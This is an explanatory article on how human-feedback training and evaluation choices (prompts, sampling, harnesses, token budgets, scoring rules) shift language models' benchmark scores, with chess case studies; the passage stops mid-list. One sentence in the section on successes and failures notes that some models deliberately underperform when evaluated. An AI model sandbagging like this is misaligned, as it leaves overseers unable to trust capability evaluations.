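# How human-feedback training and evaluation effort change the measured abilities of language models

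## What a capability score measures

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers use benchmarks to measure what these models can do. A benchmark is a set of tasks, such as programming problems or chess games, and a rule for scoring the results. Researchers usually report the outcome as a single number for each model.

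A capability score measures a model together with the setup used to test it. Testers choose a version of the model's weights (the billions of parameters that training adjusts), write a prompt, set the sampling options, put software around the model, limit how much text it can read and write, and decide what counts as success. Changing any of these can move the score, sometimes enough to reverse a ranking, as when an older OpenAI model built for plain text continuation beat newer chat models at chess. Researchers use the term *elicitation* for the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, examples, sampling, tools or further training. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, a capability claim that omits the elicitation "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

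### Weights: from base model to chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training for conversation, also gave the right name, but stopped after two sentences. A marker who searches for the name would pass both answers, while one who wants a clean answer would pass only Tülu's.

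Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, in this case demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. Next, paid labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. The difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a labeler would prefer one to the other. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. The language model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and the algorithm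 adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here π is the model in training, which gives each possible answer a probability; x is a prompt from the training set D; y is an answer sampled from the model; and r_θ(x, y) is the score that the reward model, with weights θ, gives that answer. The symbol 𝔼 means an average, and π_ref is the model as it was when this stage began. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from π_ref. For answers drawn from the new model, it averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one,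 so it is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. β sets the strength of the penalty for drift, so a larger β more tightly limits how far the model moves from π_ref to increase reward. Ouyang and colleagues also tried an extra term, weighted by γ, that rewards the model for still giving high probability to pretraining text.

The formula has no term for correctness. A right answer earns reward only to the extent that labelers preferred right answers and the reward model learned that preference. If the labelers' prompts never involve a skill, the objective does not directly reward improving it, and only the drift penalty (and the γ term, where there is one) helps preserve it.

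Later recipes add stages. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model; *preference tuning* covers both DPO and RLHF. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human approval with a check, such as whether the final answer is correct or a test passes. Tülu 3 was trained first on about a million examples, then on about a million preference pairs, and finally with verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. Companies then offer the result either as a completion model, which continues plain text, or as a chat model, which accepts only messages in a user and assistant format.

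### Prompt and sampling

InstructGPT and GPT-3 have the same architecture and differ only in their weights. At the largest size, labelers preferred InstructGPT's output 85% of the time. Better prompting closes part of that gap without any training. Two of InstructGPT's developers held a competition in which each spent an hour looking for the opening text that would best get GPT-3 to follow instructions. When GPT-3 was given the winning text before every prompt, labelers preferred InstructGPT's output only 71% of the time.

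A capability score also depends on sampling, the way software draws tokens from the probabilities a model outputs. The main setting is temperature, and raising it makes the draw favor the most likely tokens less, so the outputs vary more. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's early programming model Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with automatic tests. For one version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 when the model had one attempt at each problem and 0.8 when it had a hundred, since varied attempts help when only one of them has to work.

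The usual measure for several attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single sample is right with probability p, and the samples are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each sample from a model has a 20% chance of being right, ten independent samples are all wrong with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11. At least one of the ten is therefore right about 89% of the time.

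This holds for one problem, and it misleads when p is an average over many. Take a model with a 20% chance on every problem, and another that always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 20% with one sample. With ten samples, one scores 89% and the other still scores 20%. Codex fell somewhere between these extremes: it solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred, whereas a uniform 28.8% chance would have cracked practically every problem. To avoid the error of plugging an observed success rate into the short formula, Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged

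$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

over the problems. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n are all failures.

### Harness, token budget and scoring rule

The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model during a test. It supplies inputs, tools and memory and carries out the model's actions. In a chess test, for example, the game has to reach a language model as text, which can take several formats. Portable Game Notation (PGN) records a whole game, starting with a header that lists the players and result, followed by the moves in Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN), where "Nf3" means a knight moves to f3. Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) describes a single position in one line. The Universal Chess Interface (UCI) format gives a move as its start and end squares, such as "g1f3".

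In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had models play chess against an opponent that moved at random. Their standard harness offered three actions: fetch the board, fetch the list of legal moves, or make a move in UCI format. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its low reasoning setting, scored 73.3%, with a draw counting as half a win. When the harness put the board and legal moves in the prompt and left moving as the only action, the same model scored 96.7%. Showing the board as FEN instead of the default diagram gave 95.0%. With 30 games per setting, luck could explain some of the difference, but the rise from 22 points to 29 is probably too large to be luck alone.

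A token budget caps how much text a model may read and write on one task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, raised the budget from one million to ten million tokens on FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics. Scores rose by an average of 11.7 percentage points across six models. The sample was only 12 problems, and the gain varied between models by almost as much as the average gain.

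Finally, a score depends on the scoring rule. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers and gave credit if any of them was right. When they rescored the runs that gave no correctness feedback, counting only the first or only the last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. The scoring rule can also change which ability a test measures. In *LLM CHESS*, a model forfeits the game if it fails three times in a row to choose a valid action, or goes ten turns of conversation without moving. The 29 models without special reasoning training lost 72% of their games through such forfeits and under 3% by checkmate, so their scores mostly measure how well they followed the harness's instructions, and only slightly how well they played chess.

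For games against opponents of known strength, the usual scale is Elo. A player with rating R who meets an opponent with rating R_opp has an expected score of

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_{\mathrm{opp}}-R)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 10/11, about 0.91, so the stronger player should collect ten points for every one that the weaker player takes. Only differences enter the formula, which means that a rating has no meaning outside the pool of players that produced it. Kolasani and colleagues tied theirs to the website chess.com by playing models against an engine with fixed ratings on that site's scale, then solving for the R at which the expected total equals the actual one. (The reward model in RLHF rests on nearly the same arithmetic, with answers in place of players.)

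### Three meanings of "capability"

People use the word "capability" for at least three different things, and many disputes about what models can do come from confusing them.

*Default performance* is the score a model gets with the standard prompt, one attempt, and the benchmark's default harness and budget. It is a fair guide to what a casual user will get.

*Best performance with a stated effort* is the score a model reaches after testers have worked to raise it and have described what they did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, under which testers may fine-tune the model, optimize prompts, run several copies together and connect useful tools, with effort scaled to the resources of a plausible attacker. The review gives the policy partial credit because it doesn't specify those resources or how much computing goes into the fine-tuning.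 *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that averages over hundreds of tasks are unsuitable for this purpose, and recommends using a few tasks in which people step in to clear obstacles such as a CAPTCHA or a crashed server.

*The upper limit* is the best performance that any arrangement could get from the weights. Nobody knows it for any model of interest, since nobody can try every arrangement. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that developers' own evaluations are lower bounds, which an outsider with a better harness or more compute can exceed, and that developers should publish them as lower bounds and state the conditions under which they were run.

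According to the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts this account, which separates competence from performance. But it is unclear what trying means for a base model that only continues text, and whether fine-tuning gets the model to try or teaches it something new depends on that meaning.

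### Successes, failures and outside help

A model can do a task if at least one arrangement of prompt, tools and budget works, so a single successful run is enough to show that it can. A failed run is only weak evidence that it cannot, because that would require every arrangement to fail. The prompt may have been unclear, a tool may have been awkward to use, or the budget may have run out halfway. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which some models can do when under evaluation.

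A single success may be luck, so McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model succeeded in at least two independent runs. A model may also succeed because its training data contained tasks very like the test. Failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when evaluators have tried more ways to get it to succeed. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to ten million added 0.3 points. This is decent evidence that a shortage of tokens wasn't what limited the models on that test, though a different harness might still improve their scores.

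A model's success may also be partly due to the evaluation harness. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra fine-tuning, and it solved 37.7% of problems with one sample per problem. With a hundred samples per problem, it solved 44.5% when the model's own probabilities were used to choose among them, and 77.5% when the benchmark's tests were used instead. Codex-S wrote all of the correct programs, but the last 33 points depended on using the tests to identify them. The 77.5% figure therefore applies only to programmers who have such tests.

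A rough way to tell whether a change reveals ability or supplies it is to check whether the change adds information about the right answer. A larger token budget or a clearer board diagram adds none, but telling the model that its last answer was wrong does. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard expert questions, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they did not. Even the 9.3-point gain includes some help, because any correct submission earned credit and the models didn't have to choose which of their answers was right.

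The same tool can help one model and hinder another. When *LLM CHESS* removed the list of legal moves, xAI's Grok 3 Mini fell from 61.7% to 36.7%, while o4-mini rose from 73.3% to 86.7%. Grok 3 Mini had apparently relied on the list to make up for a weak grasp of the rules or the position.

Further training is the hardest case to classify, because it can draw out abilities a model already has or add new ones. Lambert describes an "elicitation" view, in which post-training draws out what the model learned in pretraining. He cites OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose benchmark average rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. That gain fits the elicitation view, but it could also have come from new training data that taught the model things it lacked. Lambert expects the view to hold only for light post-training, and to fail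 for frontier models as developers devote a growing share of their computing to reinforcement learning.

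## Test scores before and after human-feedback training

Developers can give a model the same tests before and after human-feedback training. OpenAI published two such comparisons, for GPT-3 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in 2023. Developers have since changed their training methods, but the comparisons show that the same training can move human approval, accuracy and the model's confidence in different directions.

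### InstructGPT

OpenAI used a screening test to pick about 40 contractors, who supplied the demonstrations and rankings used to train GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Two contractors comparing the same pair of answers chose the same one about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also tested reward models on labelers whose rankings weren't used in training. The models predicted those labelers' choices about 70% of the time, nearly as often as the labelers agreed with each other.

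Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The small model is unlikely to have contained more knowledge than the large one, but it was better at doing what the prompt asked. In an example the team chose to show this, the prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. The full-sized GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, as though continuing a list of writing exercises, while the full-sized InstructGPT wrote the story. RLHF on the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

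Results on standard language tests were more mixed. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when each prompt included a few worked examples. F1 measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in a reference answer, and BLEU measures how much a translation shares phrases with a reference translation.

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
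|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, questions that need reasoning over a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, picking the likely continuation (% right) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, whether a passage implies a claim (% right) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

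Plain RLHF lowered scores by 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation, but raised RTE scores by 10. The developers called such losses an "alignment tax". Some of the loss may reflect a change in style, since F1 scores fall when a model answers in a full, friendly sentence and the reference answer is two words long. It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone how much of the loss is due to style and how much to reduced skill.

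To reverse the declines in test scores, the team used the extra term in the training objective that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. They mixed in eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement learning episodes (an episode is one answer written and scored). Scores returned to GPT-3's level on SQuADv2 and exceeded it on HellaSwag, but stayed slightly below it on DROP and translation. Labelers liked the model trained with the extra term about as much as the one trained without it.

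Strengthening the penalty for drift worked much less well. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the team raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to a hundred times its usual value. The reward fell sharply, and the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover. This is probably because the penalty compares the new model with the old one only on customers' prompts, most of which asked for writing or brainstorming and did not resemble a reading test. Pretraining text is far more varied than those prompts. But even with pretraining text mixed in, the small model's scores on both reading tests fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below when the team trained it for twice as long.

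OpenAI also tried the opposite approach by fine-tuning GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks with instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Training on test-like tasks evidently prepared the models poorly for what customers wanted, much as training on customers' prompts had prepared InstructGPT poorly for some of the tests.

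### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base model with the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of a range of school and professional exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed by much more, some up and some down. Chance explains part of this variation. On a 60-question exam, a model that gets three quarters of such questions right has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so a change of that size on one exam is weak evidence of a change in ability. The average is better evidence, and it suggests that RLHF had little effect on the knowledge these exams test.

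The comparison leaves out essays and other free responses, which the report describes as hard to compare fairly. A base model needs careful prompting to write an answer at all, so an essay score would partly measure how well it follows instructions.

RLHF noticeably worsened GPT-4's calibration. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it rates as 70% likely are correct. The base model came close to this on multiple-choice questions, but the post-trained model did much worse. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, describes the same risk for RLHF models in general and adds that they concentrate their probability on fewer outputs. An exam average does not measure these changes. Both versions of GPT-4 got about the same number of questions right, but the base model's probabilities would have been more useful for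 deciding which answers to check.

### How a score can move without new knowledge

The RLHF objective, which rewards high-scoring answers and penalizes drift from the starting model, helps to explain these results. Take a single prompt x. Moving a little probability from one answer to another changes the average reward by the difference between their scores. It changes the penalty by β times the difference between their values of log(π/π_ref), where π is the new model and π_ref the starting one. At the optimum no such move can help, so the quantity

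$$r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

must be the same for every answer y. Solving for π gives

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\theta(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal result of RLHF is therefore the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled.

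Suppose a question has one correct answer, which starts at 20%, and one wrong answer at 80%, and that β is 0.5. If the reward favors the correct answer by 1, its weight grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, relative to the wrong one:

$$\frac{0.2\times 7.39}{0.2\times 7.39+0.8}\approx 0.65$$

If a tester always takes the model's most probable answer, this question would be scored wrong before human-feedback training and right after it. But the starting model already gave the right answer one time in five, so fifty samples from it would almost certainly have included that answer.

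Now let the reward favor the wrong answer by 1. The correct answer falls to

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times 7.39}\approx 0.033$$

Fifty independent samples from the model would still contain the correct answer about 81% of the time, since the chance that all fifty miss is 0.967⁵⁰, or about 19%. With only one attempt, though, the model now looks as though it has lost the ability.

A reward model can easily score a wrong answer above a right one. If the wrong answer scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that labelers would choose it about 73% of the time, which could happen if it is better written or its mistake is hard to spot. In a mild example, InstructGPT was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. It wrote that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed several possibilities, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues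 suspected that this happened partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows.

The same arithmetic may explain how models lose calibration. For example, a calibrated base model might give a confident-sounding kind of answer with 20% probability, and that answer would be right 20% of the time. If labelers like the tone, training may raise the probability to 65% without making the answer right any more often.

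Real training does not reach this optimum. OpenAI set β at 0.02, and at that value a lead of 1 would multiply the odds by e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹, leaving almost no probability for any other answer. The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so changing its answers to one prompt also affects its answers to others.

A neural network gives practically every answer some probability, so RLHF could in theory turn a one-in-a-billion answer into the usual one just by reweighting. At OpenAI's β, a reward lead of about 0.4 would be enough, but it would be odd to say that the model could "already" give that answer. In practice, reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model writes. InstructGPT's training ran for 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight answers per prompt, so a one-in-a-billion answer would almost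 never have come up. Fine-tuning on examples doesn't have this limit, because someone else writes the answers.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Researchers need copies of a model from after each stage of post-training to see what each stage changes, but companies seldom release them. The Allen Institute for AI releases them for its open Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, also shows large gains before post-training begins. After ordinary pretraining, the developers put the 7-billion-parameter model through "midtraining", a shorter run on a different mix of text. The aggregate score that gained most rose from 23.5 to 59.8, then fell to 54.4 when they extended the length of text that the model could handle. A base model of 2025 has therefore had much more preparation than GPT-3 had in 2020, and a before-and-after comparison that starts from the base model will miss these gains.

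Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 versions of this 7-billion-parameter model. The Think versions write out their reasoning before answering, while the Instruct versions answer directly. Both lines went through fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning with DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

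Olmo 3's training recipe now involves almost no human judgment. Two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the 2.3 million reasoning examples for Think. The preference pairs came largely from delta learning, which pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and treats the stronger model's answer as better. For Instruct, the developers added pairs judged by a GPT model. Olmo 3's results are therefore evidence of what preference tuning does today, but only indirect evidence of what human feedback does.

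On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model got 56% right when it gave its single most probable answer. Think scored 92% after fine-tuning and 93% after all three stages, so almost all of the gain came from imitating the examples. With sixteen samples per problem, every version, including the base model, solved between 94% and 97%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-training made the model more reliable but not more capable.

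That seems right for GSM8K, with two reservations. The sixteen-sample scores are so close to the maximum that they could not show any large growth in ability. Also, a grader who checks only the final number will accept an answer that is correct by luck, which becomes more likely with each extra sample. Harder tests leave more room for doubt, because Think still answered only about half of a set of competition geometry problems correctly after fine-tuning.

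Some of Think's advantage also comes from the extra text it writes for each question. When the researchers made it skip its reasoning, accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on both HumanEval and the geometry problems. They had never trained the model to answer without reasoning, so the drop probably overstates how much it depends on writing things out.

Reinforcement learning can raise particular scores because developers train for them. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the generation before Olmo 3, describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on GSM8K problems, the MATH competition set, and prompts with checkable constraints to improve those scores, which did rise. Such a gain may reflect general skill or practice on one type of question. Karouzos and colleagues found that between 7% and 30% of the material in six of their fifteen tests overlapped with Olmo 3's post-training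 data. The six included HumanEval and two parts of MATH but not GSM8K, so the rise in the GSM8K score from 56% to 92% is harder to attribute to memorized questions.

### Fewer different answers

If training raises the probability of favored answers, the rest must become less likely, so samples from the model should be more alike. Kirk and colleagues, cited by Karouzos and colleagues, found that answers became more similar after RLHF, both for the same prompt and across different prompts.

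The Olmo 3 study tried to find which training stages reduce the variety of a model's answers. The researchers drew sixteen answers to each prompt, converted them into vectors that represent their meaning, and measured the average distance between them. They compared only the final answers, without the reasoning text. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the fifteen tasks.

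| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from fine-tuning, which involves no reward. Think learned from the writing of only two models and came to answer like them. DPO reduced variety more in the Instruct line, which had more left to lose. The two lines are not fully independent, because the developers started Instruct from the fine-tuned Think model. Broader training data then restored some of the variety Think had lost, and Instruct's first loss is the part that was not restored.

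The simple reweighting account does not easily explain RL-Zero. Its training had no penalty for drifting from the base model, so in theory it could have collapsed onto a single answer per prompt, yet it kept nearly everything. One plausible explanation is that the training changed these models only slightly. With one attempt, they scored between 49% and 61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model.

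Less variety makes repeated sampling less useful. The researchers estimated that sixteen answers from the base model contained about 3.4 distinct ones, while sixteen from either finished model contained about 1.8. On GSM8K the figure fell to 1.3, so the fifteen samples after the first added almost nothing. Scoring with many samples can therefore make a base model look better relative to its finished version, because the base model gains more from extra tries.

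A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, which is not a loss, so the researchers measured variety again among correct answers only. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions in ways a program can check, 83% of the drop remained, so the model had settled on fewer ways of getting the task right. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, only 38% remained, because most of the lost variety had been in wrong programs.

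Stories show a less obvious kind of narrowing. Think's stories used a wider range of words and phrases than the base model's, but their meanings were much more alike, so a reader who asked for sixteen would get much the same story in different words. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the stories of both finished models to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

### A prompt that suits only one of the two models

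All of these comparisons depend on putting the question in a form that both models can use. In the InstructGPT paper, the prompt determined whether RLHF raised or lowered the smaller models' scores on a test of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Without examples in the prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 got 59% right, slightly above chance, and its version after plain RLHF got 82%. With fifteen labeled examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 84% and the RLHF version got 79%. Models with 6 billion parameters showed the same reversal, but at the largest size the two versions scored about the same with either prompt.

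The examples showed GPT-3 what kind of answer the test required, and RLHF had already trained the other model to infer this from the question. A prompt without examples therefore mostly measures how well a model can identify the task, while a prompt with examples comes closer to measuring whether it can tell a good review from a bad one.

How fully InstructGPT's losses appear to be repaired also depends on whether the prompt contains examples. On DROP, the full-sized model with pretraining text mixed into its training trailed GPT-3 by 2 points when the prompt included four worked passages, and by 12 when it included none. Someone who tested only without examples would have reported a serious loss of reading skill, even though adding them could recover most of it.

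Following instructions well can also lower a model's score. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, the full-sized model after plain RLHF gave true and informative answers 75% of the time, against 25% for GPT-3. When both models were also told to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the RLHF model's share of truthful answers rose from 76% to 94%. But many of those answers were uninformative, so its share of true and informative answers fell to 59%. GPT-3 largely answered as before and scored 24% on the same measure.

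Giving each model its own best prompt is fairer, but it also introduces differences between the prompts. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 at each stage of post-training, and gives the base models three example answers because they are unstable when asked directly. Those examples also show the model how to lay out an answer, so the researchers prompted each base model once with the examples' lists and emphasis marks and once with them removed. The weights are the same in both cases, so any difference between the two sets of answers comes from the prompt. A study that used only one version could mistake the prompt's effect for an effect of training.

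## Chess: why an older completion model beat newer chat models

On September 18, 2023, the programmer Grant Slatton (2023) reported that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model OpenAI had just released, played chess at about 1800 Elo, roughly the strength of a good club player. Slatton had recently tried to build a chess program on GPT-4, a generally stronger model that OpenAI offered to the public only in chat form. He had expected a rating of about 1000, but GPT-4 lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. He thought RLHF had damaged the chat models' ability to play chess, but not the completion model's.

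Later evidence suggests a different explanation, that OpenAI's models had probably learned from more good chess games than other developers' models, and that the chat format made it hard for them to use much of what they had learned. It is still unclear whether RLHF also did lasting damage to their chess ability.

### The first tests

Slatton had changed the prompt as well as the model. GPT-4 had received long instructions, descriptions of the board and requests to reason step by step. The completion model received only the start of a PGN record, with a header in the style of a grandmaster game, and continued the text with the next move. With this prompt it readily beat Level 4 of Stockfish on the website Lichess and lost respectably to Level 5. Slatton estimated the levels' ratings at 1700 and 2000. (Stockfish is a chess engine that no human can beat at full strength, so testers use weakened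 settings.) Slatton saw no illegal moves. Another user had the completion model play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and found that 99.7% of its 8,000 moves were legal.

Four days later, Nicholas Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, described a Lichess bot that let anyone play the model. On each turn, his program sent the model a header that named Garry Kasparov (rated 2900) and Magnus Carlsen (rated 2800) as the players, along with every move so far. The model was given no board and kept no memory between turns, so it had to work out the position from the moves each time. It still played well in positions that Carlini believed had never appeared online, so it probably wasn't relying on memorized games.

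Over a few thousand moves, the model never produced an invalid one, and the closest it came was caused by a bug in the harness. In PGN, kingside castling is written O-O and queenside castling is written O-O-O. When a colleague of Carlini's castled kingside, the prompt ended in "O-O" with no space after it, and the model continued with "-O", which changed the colleague's move to queenside castling. Carlini fixed this by adding a space.

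### Ratings from hundreds of games

These reports rested on a few games or on one setup. For *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023), Mathieu Acher spent up to $100 on 878 games with four OpenAI models. He set Stockfish at several strengths, estimated at 1300 to 2000 Elo, and calculated each model's rating from its share of the points and the average rating of its opponents. The table covers the games against Stockfish. The last column counts a game with an illegal move as a loss.

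| Model | Offered as | Games | Games with an illegal move | Points in the fully legal games | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | completion | 439 | 16% | 142 of 369 | 1696 |
| GPT-4 | chat | 94 | 32% | 4.5 of 64 | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | chat | 30 | 93% | 0 of 2 | none |
| text-davinci-003 | completion | 52 | 98% | 0 of 1 | none |

With a rating gap of 391, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct should take about 90% of the points in games against GPT-4. The ratings are rough because Stockfish's strength at a given setting varies with its version and hardware, and because GPT-4 scored so few points. But the gap is too wide for these sources of error to explain all of it.

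Illegal moves don't explain the gap either. When Acher excluded every game that contained one, the gap shrank only from 391 points to 372, so GPT-4 was also choosing bad legal moves. The completion format can't be the whole explanation, since text-davinci-003, an earlier completion model, got through only one game against Stockfish without an illegal move and lost it in 16 moves.

The 16% figure for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct makes its grasp of the rules look worse than it was. In 49 of the 70 games, the "illegal move" was the text "1-0", which in PGN means that White has won. The model was playing Black in 48 of those games, and 44 of the 48 positions were clearly lost, according to Stockfish. The model was continuing a game record, and records often stop at positions like these, where a human player would have resigned. Most of the other failures were pawn promotions that didn't name the new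 piece, or the opening bracket of a comment. Acher counted only eight real mistakes about how pieces move, three of which involved moving a pinned piece and exposing the king to check. Nearly all of GPT-4's illegal moves were real mistakes.

Sampling temperature also affected the rating. At temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had a rating of 1742 with illegal moves counted as losses. At 0.8, its rating was 1519. One unlikely move can lose a game, and a player cannot retry a move the way a programmer can retry code that fails its tests.

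Acher's results show that two chat models played worse than one completion model. This is weaker than his claim that they are the first solid evidence that training for chat makes GPT worse at a well-defined problem. He had no version of GPT-4 from before its chat training, and he did not know what chess data any of the models had seen. He also had to prompt the chat models differently, because they tended to explain the game instead of moving when he gave them a PGN record. He told them to act as a grandmaster and sent each move as a separate message. That format may have made GPT-4 play much worse. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* reports that gpt-3.5-turbo, when fine-tuned on chess, did much better with the game in a single block than with the moves split between messages.

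### A prompt that made ChatGPT play legally

There was already some evidence that the chat models could do better. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a "magic prompt" that a friend of the writer had found in an online comment. The prompt told ChatGPT that it was a grandmaster playing Black, that it should win as quickly as possible, and that it should reply with only its next move in algebraic notation. The user then sent the complete game so far with every message.

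Without this prompt, the version of ChatGPT built on GPT-3.5 could no longer find a legal move by move 8 in one game and move 14 in another. The writer estimated that with the prompt, ChatGPT played at about 1000 Elo and kept to legal moves for 20 to 30 moves. It checkmated the weakest Lichess version of Stockfish on move 22. Against the next level, it was ahead by two queens and a rook when it tried to capture its own queen on move 33. It also beat the writer, who had played a bizarre opening to avoid positions in the training data.

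Six games are too few to measure a rating, but they show that the model could follow the rules through a complete game, although it had seemed unable to in ordinary conversation. GPT-4 gained less from the prompt because it could already play legally for a long time without it.

The writer guessed that the prompt worked because it repeated the whole game. Game records in pretraining data mostly run from start to finish without interruption, while a conversation splits the record up. Readers suggested sending the position as FEN, which would save the model from reconstructing the board. When the writer had GPT-3.5 keep a FEN description of the board, it made its first illegal move on move 7. FEN gives the position in a more convenient form, but GPT-3.5's training data probably contained much less of it than of ordinary game records.

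### Thirteen models against the weakest Stockfish

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight compared 13 models in a post called *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* and found that only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did well. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), every model played Stockfish on a low setting and got the same instructions to act as a grandmaster, use standard notation and choose the next move.

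Models could not forfeit a game in this test by making an illegal move. A reader's comment on Hackaday quotes Dynomight as saying that the software restricted open models to legal moves. It asked OpenAI's models for a move up to ten times, then picked a legal one at random if none was legal. Because the software supplied part of the skill, the results reflect the quality of the moves more than the models' knowledge of the rules. The random moves would also have weakened the play of any OpenAI model that often failed to find a legal move.

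Rauno, in *Rauno's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, lists the four explanations that Dynomight proposed:

- Large base models can play chess, and instruction tuning (post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions) destroys the skill.
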